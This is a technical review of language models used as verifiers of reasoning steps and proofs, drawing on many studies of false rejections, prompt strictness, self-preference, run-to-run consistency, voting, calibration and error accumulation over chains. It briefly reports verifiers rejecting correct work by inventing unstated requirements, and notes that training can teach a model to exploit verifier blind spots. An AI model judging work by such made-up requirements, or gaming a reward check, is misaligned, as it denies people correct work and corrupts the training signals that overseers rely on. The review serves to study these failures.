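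Verifiers can reject correct answers by adding requirements. Claude Opus 4.7 rejected an answer that correctly described GitHub's filters for code that matches public code, because it didn't explicitly call the filter a necessary safeguard. A verifier can also replace the stated requirement with a different one. DeepSeek V4 Pro had to check that an assistant wrote to the user in Chinese, but it accepted English because the user had written in English.

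Many false rejections have no such explanation. In the study by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, one of the two researchers read 50 of Ministral's false rejections and judged that 41 were wrong, 8 were defensible on a stricter reading, and 1 probably reflected a mistake in the benchmark's label. In one case the model's output called 5 trees × 6 lemons × 10 years = 300 correct but still rejected the step over its "unit isolation". In a similar example from Zhou and colleagues, a step multiplied the sides of a 4-by-5-yard rectangle, and Qwen3-8B faulted it for leaving unclear which side was the length, which makes no difference to the area.

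Finally, a verifier can reject a flawed proof for the wrong reason. Naik and colleagues ran error-hunting prompts on two of the smaller models and compared the errors the models reported with notes on what was wrong with each proof. About 15% of the reported errors didn't match the notes. GPT-5 Mini had written the notes and the researchers checked only 15 of the 140, so some mismatches may come from mistakes in the notes. Balanced accuracy counts the rejection of a flawed proof as correct even when the reason given is wrong and would mislead anyone trying to fix the proof.

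### Strict and lenient prompts

When a verifier starts to reject more faulty steps, it may have become better at telling good from bad, or it may just be rejecting more of everything. Signal detection theory, a branch of statistics, separates the two. Let *H* be the share of faulty items a verifier rejects and *F* the share of sound items it rejects. Its discrimination is

*d*′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*),

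where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.975) ≈ 1.96. A change in strictness alone moves *H* and *F* in the same direction and leaves *d*′ where it was.

In the test by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, Qwen3.6-27B without reasoning rejected 90.8% of flawed solutions and 18.5% of sound ones, so its *d*′ is 1.33 − (−0.90), or about 2.2. If a designer made it lenient enough to reject only 5% of sound solutions, with the same *d*′, it would reject about 72% of flawed ones instead of 91%.

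The prompt can greatly change how strict a verifier is. In the study by Naik and colleagues, the strict step-by-step prompt lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points. This prompt brought false acceptances close to zero for most models, so the drop came from rejecting sound proofs. Accuracy on sound proofs counts for half of balanced accuracy, so a 27.3-point drop means that GPT-5.2 rejected at least another 55% of the sound proofs. The researchers suggest that a model checking one step at a time may miss the larger structure that makes a puzzling step valid.

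Verifiers can fail to identify errors even when prompted to be extremely suspicious. The strictest of the error-hunting prompts instructed gpt-oss-120B to assume a proof was wrong unless it was absolutely convinced otherwise. The model correctly identified the error in 108 of 140 flawed proofs.

The same instruction can help one model and hurt another. In the trial by Peng and colleagues, the strict prompt changed scores on coding trajectories by −9.2 to +11.8 points, depending on the model. A more flexible prompt, which accepted equivalent wording, lowered the scores of five of the six models. These figures are imprecise because the trial used only a fifth of the items. Its smallest category had about 18 requirements, of which perhaps three were unmet, and changing the verdict on one of those three would move a model's overall score by about 4 points.

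Zhou and colleagues show the trade-off more clearly. They compared a basic prompt with one that told the model to be more critical. The *ProcessBench* rows average its four sets of problems:

| | Sound solutions accepted, basic → critical | First errors located, basic → critical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B, *ProcessBench* | 85.5% → 60.5% | 12.0% → 16.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, *ProcessBench* | 82.2% → 83.2% | 55.2% → 60.6% |
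| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, *Hard2Verify* | 94.0% → 78.6% | 12.8% → 18.0% |

With the critical prompt, the smallest model found a few more errors but rejected far more sound solutions. On the easier benchmark, Qwen3-8B found more errors and rejected fewer sound solutions, so the prompt seems to have made it check more carefully there. On the much harder problems in *Hard2Verify*, it found more errors but also rejected more sound solutions. Asking for rigour probably helps when the model is able to do the checking, and otherwise mostly makes it more likely to reject solutions, whether or not they are sound.

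Strictness can also change unintentionally. Mazaheri and Mazaheri added to the conversation a finished exchange in which the model had checked and repaired a different solution. Compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length, this lowered false rejections by 2.8 to 11.5 points in all 15 combinations of model and wording, but did not measurably improve the models' ability to tell correct work from incorrect work. A verifier tested in fresh conversations may therefore be more lenient when used in long ones. Two models from Google's Gemma family hardly responded even to explicit instructions to be strict or lenient, so not every verifier's strictness can be adjusted by instruction.

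There is some evidence that a verifier leans towards a verdict before it writes its analysis. Zhou and colleagues altered Qwen3-8B's internal activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) at the paragraph breaks in its analysis. Pushing them one way cut missed errors by up to a third, and the other way cut false rejections by up to 56.5%. The analysis changed along with the verdict. In the example with *x* + 44, the altered model did the sum and found the mistake. So the model could already catch the error, and its first analysis may have been little more than a justification for accepting.

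### Which error matters more?

As the *Hard2Verify* figures in the previous section showed, many rejections are mistaken when faulty steps are rare. Suppose 5% of steps are wrong, and a verifier catches 85% of them while rejecting 5% of sound steps. Its balanced accuracy is 90%. Out of 2,000 steps, 100 are wrong and 1,900 are sound:

| | Sound steps (1,900) | Faulty steps (100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
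| **Verifier accepts** | 1,805 | 15 |
| **Verifier rejects** | 95 | 85 |

Of the 180 steps the verifier rejects, only 85 (about 47%) are faulty. Catching every faulty step would raise that share to 51%, while halving the rate at which it rejects correct steps would raise it to 64%.

If human reviewers look only at the rejected steps, more than half of their work is wasted, and they may stop taking the warnings seriously. They also never see the 15 faulty steps that the verifier accepted. Which error is worse depends on how scarce the reviewers' time is and how much harm a missed mistake would do. Some false alarms are quick to dismiss. In the sample that Mazaheri and Mazaheri checked, none of the 21 false rejections over arithmetic or algebra was defensible, compared with 7 of the 20 over logic.

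For **filtering**, false acceptances usually matter more. The verifier in the table reduces the share of faulty steps from 5% to 0.8%, and the 95 false rejections only mean writing some steps again. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, analyse a system that keeps sampling whole answers until the verifier accepts one. If a model is right with probability *a*, and the verifier accepts right answers with probability *t* and wrong ones with probability *f*, the accepted answer is right with probability

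*at* / (*at* + (1 − *a*)*f*).

If 60% of proposed steps are sound, and the verifier accepts 90% of sound steps and 30% of unsound ones, then 82% of the steps it accepts are sound. Halving the false acceptance rate raises this to 90%, whereas eliminating false rejections raises it only to 83%. False rejections matter more when the system can make only a few attempts or when sound steps are rare.

For **rewards**, both errors do harm. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many solutions, and training makes the ones that earn a reward more likely. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) describes the effect of random verifier errors with a single number,

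*J* = 1 − false acceptance rate − false rejection rate,

which equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one. The verifier in the table has a *J* of 0.8. Learning slows as *J* falls and stops at zero, and below zero the model gets worse. By this formula the two errors are equally bad, but Gupta and Joshi report that false acceptances cost more in practice. In an experiment on writing code with *J* at 0.3, the trained model scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances, against 20.8 with a perfect verifier. Real errors are often less benign than random ones. If a certain kind of bad solution reliably gets accepted, training can teach the model to produce it.

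### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Peng and colleagues found that the errors made by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview overlapped by an average of only 16.1% on research reports and 20.6% on coding trajectories. How strict a model was also varied by task. On coding, GPT-5.4 was strict and often treated optional conditions as compulsory, while the other two sometimes overlooked missing steps. On research reports, GPT-5.4 was among the lenient models and Claude was strict.

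An overlap of 16% sounds like near-independence, but it is well above chance. Assume that overlap means the errors two models share, divided by all the errors that either makes. If each model errs at random on 7% of items, roughly the rate on the research reports, the expected overlap is 0.07 / (2 − 0.07), or under 4%. An overlap of 16.1% corresponds to a correlation ρ of about 0.22 between the models' errors. A standard formula for the number of independent votes that *n* correlated judges are worth is

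*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ),

which gives only about three for nine such judges. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that found even less diversity, with nine leading models worth about two votes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites another, on more than 350 models, in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. Part of any overlap may come from the benchmark, since a wrong label makes every model that got the item right look mistaken.

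### Are models lenient towards their own reasoning?

If similar models miss the same errors, a model should be especially likely to miss errors in its own work. Lu, Teehan and colleagues tested this with 37 models, which judged whole answers to nine sets of problems. Models that were better at solving the problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own model family than weaker solvers did, but slightly fewer from other families. Verifiers also accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions were more similar to their own.

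A model can miss mistakes in its own solutions without favouring its own work. If it has learned a false theorem, it will use the theorem when writing and accept it when checking. Strong models also tend to check their work as they write, so the mistakes that remain have already passed one check by the same model. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but in only 1–2% of those from older Llama and Qwen models.

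*Hard2Verify* provides step-level evidence on self-preference, though from only three models. Pandit and colleagues found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more likely to accept sound steps when they had written the steps themselves. Gemini accepted 92.9% of its own sound steps but 85.1% of GPT-5's. It also caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions. This could reflect leniency, but Gemini's errors may have been harder to spot, since GPT-5 also had the most trouble with them. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted most steps whoever wrote them, so its results provide little evidence about self-preference.

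*Verification Mirage* (2026) uses medical questions about images to try to distinguish a verifier's general preference for its own answers from a particular weakness for its own errors. In its results, verifiers could favour their own answers whether right or wrong, but on average the preference was stronger for wrong ones. That difference would be expected from shared blind spots rather than simple favouritism.

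Mazaheri and Mazaheri cite an experiment in which models judged work more leniently when it appeared in the conversation as their own earlier output, but not when the prompt merely said it was theirs. Hiding the author's name is therefore unlikely to prevent this leniency. Using a verifier from a different model family is more likely to help. This is consistent with the results for SAFE, where models that checked their own steps were slightly less accurate than models that didn't check at all.

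## Does the same verifier give the same verdict twice?

A prompted verifier may accept a step on one run and reject the same step on another. One of those verdicts must be wrong, so inconsistency limits accuracy. If two runs disagree on 20% of steps, their average error rate is at least 10%.

A verdict may or may not stay the same under three conditions:

- **Repeated runs:** the prompt and the step stay exactly the same.
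- **Rewordings of the prompt:** the instruction changes but still asks for the same thing.
- **Irrelevant changes to the item:** the step changes in a way that shouldn't matter, for example if *n* replaces *x* throughout.

A verifier can be stable under one of these conditions and unstable under the others. Much of the evidence comes from models that judge whole proofs or choose the better of two answers, so it may not fully apply to judging single steps.

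### Why repeated runs disagree

Above temperature 0, a model picks each token partly by chance. At temperature 1, the coherence verifier described earlier, with a 0.70 probability of "yes", would reject the same step in about three runs out of ten. If the verifier writes an analysis first, random choices in the analysis can also change the verdict. One run may redo a calculation and find the mistake, while another only restates the calculation without checking it.

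If *p* is the probability that a run accepts the step, the probability that three runs all agree is

*p*³ + (1 − *p*)³,

which is 73% when *p* is 0.9 and only 37% when *p* is 0.7.

Repeated runs at temperature 0 often differ, even though no token is drawn at random. The differences arise because computers round numbers as they add, so the result of a long sum depends slightly on the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that servers often process a request in a batch with other users' requests, and the size of the batch can change that order. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this small difference can change which one ranks first, and the rest of the text may then change too.

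*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that this variation is negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 but significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so borderline verdicts are the most likely to change. In *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026), outputs repeated token for token when the researchers sent requests one at a time and switched off the reuse of stored work from earlier requests. Some serving software also has a deterministic mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for one such mode.

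Setting the temperature to 0 removes much but not all of the variation in verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models choose between the two answers in pairs of good answers to 29 tasks, judging each pair 50 times. At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the model's most common verdict on that pair. At temperature 0, with ten runs per pair, the figures were 2.8% and 7.9%. Yagubyan attributes the remaining variation to the servers. However, the main experiment also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, and if the temperature-0 runs did the same, the order may have caused some of the remaining changes.

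Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had 16 models judge the same items repeatedly at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 means that no verdict ever changed, average reliability was 0.943 on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers, and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench. For essay marking, *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attributes 38% to 100% of the variation between runs to the sampling temperature, depending on the model.

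Temperature 0 isn't always available either. According to *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026), users can't set the temperature of OpenAI's reasoning models while reasoning is switched on.

### How consistent are verifiers of proofs?

Naik and colleagues ran each judge three times on every proof with the same prompt and measured self-consistency as the share of proofs on which all three verdicts matched. The smaller open models were up to about 25 points less consistent than the leading commercial ones, but only about 10 points less accurate. Even the least consistent commercial model, Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, was about 7.6 points more consistent than the best open one, Qwen3.5-122B.

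More reasoning effort made the judges more consistent, perhaps because a longer analysis reaches the decisive line of the proof in most runs rather than only some. Naik and colleagues suggest that the commercial models may also have been more consistent because more training after the initial phase narrows the range of a model's outputs, but they didn't test this.

On the ProofBench dataset, Qwen3.5-35B had a self-consistency rate of 76.8%, meaning that it gave the same yes-or-no verdict in all three runs on 76.8% of the proofs. When the three verdicts aren't unanimous, two of the three possible pairs conflict, so two runs disagreed on about 15% of the proofs on average.

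The disagreements seem concentrated in a minority of items. When Naik and colleagues went up to seven runs with two of the open models, the agreement rate fell only slowly. If every proof were equally uncertain, a rate of 77% over three runs would fall to about 54% over seven. Yagubyan found the same pattern. Each model gave the same verdict every time on about a third of the 29 tasks, but on eight tasks it went against its own majority verdict more than 20% of the time.

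A verifier's total score on a benchmark can also stay steady between runs while many of its verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. Peng and colleagues estimated that the overall scores of six models on RuVerBench's coding trajectories varied between runs with standard deviations of only 0.25 to 1.08 points.

### Rewordings and irrelevant changes

Unlike the strict prompts in the previous section, a rewording that keeps the same standard for acceptance shouldn't change the verdict. Yagubyan wrote a second prompt meant to be equivalent to the first, and ran both 20 times on ten tasks with each model. The most common verdict changed in 5 of the 20 combinations of task and model. This probably overstates the effect of wording alone, because the second prompt also asked for step-by-step evaluation, and on close pairs the most common verdict might have changed even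 with the same prompt.

The usual consistency test for models that compare two answers is to swap the answers' order, which should not affect the verdict. In Norman and colleagues' tests, the median model changed its verdict after a swap on about 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of JudgeBench pairs. Llama 3.3 70B's rate rose from 7.7% on MT-Bench to 25.3% on JudgeBench, the harder set, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were steadier on JudgeBench. The researchers switched off extended reasoning in the models that have it, so those models may do better in normal use.

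A designer can test a step verifier's consistency by renaming a variable, rewording a sentence or changing the layout in copies of labelled steps, to see whether the verdict changes. These edits are the nearest equivalent to swapping the order of two answers, since a step verifier has no pair of answers to swap. As noted earlier, a finished exchange about a different solution made verifiers more lenient, which is the same kind of instability.

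Lowering the temperature may not make a verifier's verdicts much more consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) tested two small Qwen3 models and found that the instability of their preferences between two answers hardly changed between temperatures of 0.1 and 0.9. On the harder set, the smaller model's instability score was 0.379 at both temperatures, so sampling can't have caused much of the instability.

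### Consistent but wrong

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable model in the study by Norman and colleagues, with a reliability of 0.992. It also had the strongest position bias, favouring one of the two positions about 69% of the time. On JudgeBench, its chance-corrected agreement with the correct labels was the third lowest of 21 models.

*When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) compares two small models that each scored the same responses three times. Llama 3 8B was more consistent than Qwen2.5 7B (97.3% against 92.3%) but agreed less with human ratings. Llama's scores on mathematics had almost no correlation with the human ones (0.026, against 0.506 for Qwen).

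### What voting can repair

The standard remedy for inconsistency is majority voting. If each run is right with probability *p* and the runs are independent, the majority of *k* runs (for odd *k*) is right with probability

Σ C(*k*, *j*) *p*ʲ (1 − *p*)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed over every *j* greater than *k*/2,

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose which *j* runs are right. Five verdicts that are each right 80% of the time give a majority that is right 94% of the time.

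This assumes that the verifier has the same 80% chance on every item. Suppose instead that it always misjudges 12% of items and is right about 91% of the time on the rest. A single run is still right 80% of the time, but voting helps much less:

| Votes | Same chance on every item | 12% of items always misjudged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 86.0% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 87.4% |
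| 9 | 98.0% | 87.9% |

More votes cannot raise the accuracy in the last column above 88%. Voting lowers accuracy on items where the verifier is wrong more often than right. If *p*, the chance that a single vote is right, is 0.4, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

Peng and colleagues tested voting with six models at temperature 1 on a fifth of RuVerBench. On research reports, no model gained more than 1.2 points however many votes it had. On coding trajectories, the changes relative to a single vote were:

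| | 3 votes | 5 votes | 9 votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +3.3 | +4.3 | +4.0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +2.3 | +3.0 | +2.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.7 | +2.0 | +2.9 |
| GLM-5.1 | +1.1 | +1.6 | +2.8 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | +0.4 | +0.3 | +0.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | +0.6 | −0.1 | −3.6 |

Most of the average gain came within three to five votes, as expected when many errors are systematic. Qwen3.5-27B and GLM-5.1 kept improving up to nine votes, but the test had only about 170 coding requirements, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance.

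The decline of gpt-oss-120B shows how voting can lock in mistakes. On 19.8% of the requirements, most of its nine runs were wrong. A single run was right on 10.5% of these, and a majority of five on 4.4%. A majority of nine was necessarily right on none, because Peng and colleagues used the same nine runs to select these requirements. The single-run figure is more informative because it shows that the model was wrong about nine times in ten on a fifth of the requirements.

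The best evidence on individual steps shows a larger benefit from majority voting. In *ScalePRM*, Qwen3-32B checked each solution 16 times, and the majority verdict on each step became its label. These labels matched the researchers' own on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check. If errors had been independent and equally likely on every step, the majority verdicts would have matched on about 98%, so much of the remaining disagreement was probably systematic.

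For Yagubyan's models, a single run matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. Yagubyan describes the mismatches as incorrect outcomes, but the 50-run majority could itself be wrong, so these figures measure how many votes are needed for a stable verdict rather than an accurate one.

### Twelve calls with eight prompts

Naik and colleagues got more out of repeated calls by varying the prompt. Their ensemble judges a proof as follows:

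1. A general grading prompt runs five times. It asks for a mark out of 7 and approves the proof only if it deserves full marks.
2. Seven specialised prompts run once each. One looks for the first bad step, one tries sceptically to find a serious flaw, and one compares what the proof shows with what the problem asked. Another classifies every claim as valid or suspicious, and another checks the conditions of each theorem the proof uses. The last two apply standards for particular branches of mathematics.
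3. The system counts the approvals and accepts the proof if there are at least 8 out of 12.

Even if the general prompt approves a proof all five times, at least three specialised prompts must therefore also approve it. But if the general prompt rejects the proof all five times, the proof fails, because the seven remaining approvals are too few.

On ProofBench, the ensemble raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% with its best single prompt to 85.2%, and its self-consistency rate from 76.8% to 92.0%. Two runs of the whole ensemble would disagree on about 5% of proofs, down from 15%.

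Varying the prompt can remove errors that repetition can't, because a flawed proof that passes under one prompt may fail under another. Suppose the verifier approves a flawed proof 90% of the time with the general prompt, but only 30% of the time with each specialised prompt. Twelve runs of the general prompt would produce at least eight approvals more than 99% of the time. If errors under the specialised prompts are independent, the ensemble would accept the proof about 25% of the time.

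Naik and colleagues checked this explanation by running the best single prompt 12 times and choosing the best voting threshold afterwards. The repeated prompt was less accurate and less consistent than the varied ensemble. When a model is unsure about a proof, the number of approvals can fall on either side of the threshold. For example, if each call has a two-in-three chance of approving, a rule requiring 8 approvals out of 12 accepts the proof 63% of the time and rejects it the other 37%. Merging all the prompts into one long prompt worked about as well as the ordinary prompt.

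The ensemble depends on labelled data. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, revised the prompts and the voting rule over 30 rounds to maximise gpt-oss-120B's balanced accuracy on 200 labelled proofs. The researchers then used 400 more to choose among the best versions. The first 200 came from IMO-GradingBench, one of the three test sets, so the results on that set may be somewhat inflated. But the prompts also helped models that were not used in the tuning, such as Qwen3.5-35B. Someone checking a different kind of reasoning would probably need new labelled examples to choose the prompts and the threshold.

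The ensemble also left some errors in place. On IMO-GradingBench, gpt-oss-120B still accepted 14% of flawed proofs. That equals Gemini 3.1 Pro at low reasoning effort, but GPT-5.2 at high effort accepted only 5%. (The paper describes 14% as "well below" 5%, which must be a slip.)

### Can a verifier's confidence be trusted?

A verifier's confidence can help show which verdicts to doubt if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that verdicts given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. The confidence can come from the probability of the verdict token, a number the model writes when prompted, or the share of votes for the winning verdict. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns that token probabilities and stated confidence aren't interchangeable, since a model can be well calibrated on one and badly on the other.

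Calibration alone doesn't make a verifier's confidence useful for finding its errors. A verifier that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is the same whether a verdict is right or wrong. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) makes this point with a similar example.

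Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, measured stated confidence and vote shares for models that chose between two answers. The vote shares came from ten runs at temperature 0.7. The table gives the average gap, in percentage points, between confidence and actual accuracy for the models that had no special training as judges:

| | JudgeBench, stated | JudgeBench, vote share | RewardBench, stated | RewardBench, vote share |
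| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B | 18.8 | 17.1 | 3.8 | 5.9 |
| Llama 70B | 14.5 | 22.4 | 4.5 | 4.1 |
| Llama Scout | 13.1 | 28.4 | 6.7 | 20.0 |
| Qwen 32B | 10.7 | 19.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 12.7 | 10.0 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

On JudgeBench, every gap between confidence and accuracy was at least 10 points. Most gaps were much smaller on RewardBench, but its items are easier, and a model that is always very confident will look calibrated on items it nearly always gets right. Stated confidence was generally too high. Vote shares were too high for Llama models and too low for Qwen, so no single correction would suit both.

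Systematic errors are one reason vote shares can overstate how often verdicts are right. In the earlier example, where a verifier always misjudges 12% of items, all five votes agree on about two-thirds of items. Only 82% of these unanimous verdicts are right, although their vote share is 100%.

Radharapu and colleagues got better results on JudgeBench by training a small linear model to estimate, from the judge's internal activations, whether its verdict was right. This reduced the gap to between 6 and 12 points for four of the five models in the table. On RewardBench, the linear model's estimates were too low and usually worse than the judge's stated confidence. The method needs labelled verdicts and access to the judge's activations, which companies that sell access to a model don't usually provide.

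Token probabilities can be even less informative if the verifier writes an analysis first, perhaps because the analysis already determines the verdict. Qi and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini check claims against documents and answer in a fixed data format. On public datasets, the probability of the verdict token was above 0.999 at least 99% of the time, whether the verdict was right or wrong. With three Qwen3.5 models, the probability tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones. But on some of the company's own checks, GPT-4.1-mini's token probabilities separated right from wrong verdicts very well, so token probabilities are worth testing where they are available.

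VERDI, the method Qi and colleagues propose, instead looks for signs in the written analysis that the verdict may be wrong. For example, it checks how many intermediate conclusions support the final verdict and whether quotations appear in the source. A simple statistical model, fitted to labelled verdicts, combines these signs into a confidence score. On three of the company's checks with GPT-5.4-mini, the score flagged 17–23% of verdicts for human review, and these included 71–88% of the errors.

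## What happens when verdicts are combined over a whole chain?

A verifier that accepts 95% of sound steps can still reject a large share of sound chains, because each additional step is another chance to wrongly reject the chain.

### How false rejections accumulate

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects each sound step with probability *f*, its errors are independent, and a chain fails if any of its steps fails. A sound chain of *n* steps passes only if all *n* verdicts are right, so the chance of wrongly flagging it is

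1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of sound steps and its errors are independent, it flags 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, of sound ten-step chains. A system like DeepEdit, which checks each step separately against four constraints, makes 40 checks on a chain of that length. If each check wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, the system flags 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%, of sound chains. To flag no more than 5% of them, each check could wrongly reject at most about 0.5% of sound steps with one check per step, or 0.13% with four.

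False rejections also make a system look better at catching faulty chains than it is. For example, suppose a verifier misses 40% of faulty steps and wrongly rejects 5% of sound ones. A ten-step chain with one faulty step passes only if the verifier misses the error and accepts the nine sound steps, which happens 0.4 × 0.95⁹ ≈ 25% of the time. The system therefore rejects 75% of such chains, although the verifier spots only 60% of the errors.

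Finding the first error is harder. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, give the probability of success when the error is at step *j* as

(1 − *f*)ʲ⁻¹ (1 − *m*),

where *m* is the chance of missing it. For the verifier above and an error at step 8, that is about 42%.

Real errors are rarely independent. Suppose a tenth of chains are written in a style that leads the verifier to reject 32% of their sound steps, while it rejects only 2% of sound steps in other chains. It still rejects 5% of sound steps on average, but it now flags about 26% of sound ten-step chains, compared with 40% if errors were independent. In the extreme case, where it rejects either every step of a sound chain or none, it flags only 5%. Correlation therefore reduces the number of sound chains lost, but the verifier rejects the same kinds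 of chain every time, so repeating the check won't recover them.

GPT-5's results on *Hard2Verify* suggest that this correlation is substantial. The model rejected 5.65% of sound steps, and solutions had about nine steps, so independent errors would have led it to reject about 41% of sound solutions. But its balanced accuracy on whole solutions was 89.7%, so it rejected at most 21% of the sound ones. Some of the gap may instead be because many of the sound steps it rejected were in faulty solutions.

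Arkoudas and Batzoglou also found less accumulation of error than the formula predicts when models checked formal logic proofs. Accuracy held steady or fell only gradually as the proofs got longer. But accuracy was low when they gave four models 50 very long proofs of 720 to 987 lines, 41 of them sound and 9 with one planted error. Claude Opus 4.5 judged 69% correctly, GPT-5.2 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 52% and GPT-5.4 48%, while accepting every proof would have scored 82%. GPT-5.4 must have rejected at least 17 of the 41 sound proofs. At that length, one false rejection per thousand lines would be enough to flag more than half of the sound proofs. The models judged each proof in a single call, though, so this isn't a direct test of combining separate verdicts.

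### Mistake-free chains in BIG-Bench Mistake

The three prompting methods in BIG-Bench Mistake come closer to such a test, because one of them uses a single call per chain and the other two use a call per step. Tyen and colleagues report results separately for chains with no mistakes, where the verifier has to accept everything. GPT-4 passed these shares of them:

| | Average steps | Whole chain | Each step | Each step with reasoning |
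| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word sorting | 11.7 | 88.2% | 82.4% | 58.8% |
| Shuffled objects | 5.4 | 82.5% | 82.5% | 80.0% |
| Logical deduction | 8.3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Arithmetic | 5.0 | 53.2% | 46.8% | 27.4% |
| Brackets | 24.5 | 98.4% | 78.6% | 13.8% |

The logical deduction row is based on only six chains. Other models' scores fell further. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score on brackets fell from 95.7% to 4.8% and then to 0%.

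Tyen and colleagues suggest that the number of outputs is responsible. If each call has some chance of reporting a mistake, more calls make at least one report more likely. This fits the move from one call per chain to one call per step, especially on the brackets task, which has the longest chains. It doesn't fully explain the last column, because both step-by-step methods make the same number of calls. Reasoning must also have made GPT-4 more likely to reject each sound step. Assuming independent errors and chains of average length, its false rejection rate on brackets rose from about 1% to about 8% per step. An 8% rate would be tolerable in a chain of two or three steps, but over 24 steps it would reject the great majority of sound chains.

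Judging each step did help GPT-4 locate mistakes. On bracket chains that contained one, it succeeded 7.4% of the time when it read the whole chain, 40.8% when it judged each step and 43.9% when it reasoned first. The overall scores given earlier mainly reflect this gain.

### Smaller checks and premises

Splitting a chain into separate checks increases the number of verdicts but can make each one easier. Fang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *Graph of Verification* with sums arranged in a triangle, where each number is the sum of two numbers in the row before. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. When Qwen2.5-72B checked the whole triangle at once, its F1 (the harmonic mean of accuracy on sound and faulty items) was 49.5. When it checked one addition at a time, seeing only the two numbers to be added, its F1 was 98.1. To reach that score, it must have accepted at least 96% of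 the sound triangles, which means it wrongly rejected at most about 0.14% of the sound additions, a rate low enough that 28 checks rarely reject a sound triangle.

Ordinary written solutions are less tidy. For *ProcessBench*, Fang and colleagues had models check one paragraph at a time, with all the paragraphs accepted so far as context, and stop at the first failure. On competition problems from the MATH dataset, the results compared with judging the whole solution at once were:

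| | Sound solutions accepted | First errors located |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.8% → 80.7% | 23.7% → 41.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.9% → 90.3% | 45.3% → 64.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 93.1% → 79.3% | 38.4% → 65.1% |

All three models found more errors than they had when judging whole solutions. Llama also rejected more sound solutions, as the accumulation formula would suggest, but the small Qwen model accepted more of them. Qwen had apparently been so unreliable on whole solutions that the easier questions helped more than the extra calls hurt. The whole-solution figures come from the benchmark's published results, so differences in the prompts may also have contributed.

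*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) narrows the context further. For each step, a model lists the earlier steps it depends on, called its premises. The verifier then checks the step's calculation in isolation and its logic against the premises alone. In the ticket problem, it would check the logic of step 5 against steps 2 and 3, and the mistaken $0.02 in step 4 would not be in its input. A program then follows the links between steps and labels a valid step an inherited error if one of its premises failed.

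On grade-school problems that a model had answered wrongly, the share of steps with the right label was:

| | Sound steps | Steps with their own error | Inherited errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 70B, full chain | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, full chain | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

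The biggest gain is on inherited errors, but it matters least for a verdict on the whole chain, which has already failed by the time an error is inherited. The first column, which covers sound steps, matters more for how wrong verdicts accumulate. When given only the premises, Llama mislabelled 11% of sound steps, up from 3%. On MATH solutions that reached the right answer, its step accuracy fell from 96.2% to 77.9%, and GPT-4o's fell from 98.6% to 91.8%. Part of this drop probably comes from the links between steps. After one false rejection, the program labels every valid step that depends on the rejected one as an inherited error, so one wrong verdict can cause much of a sound chain to be mislabelled. The reference labels came from OpenAI's o1-preview, and Mukherjee and colleagues found problems with 5 of the 71 error labels they checked by hand.

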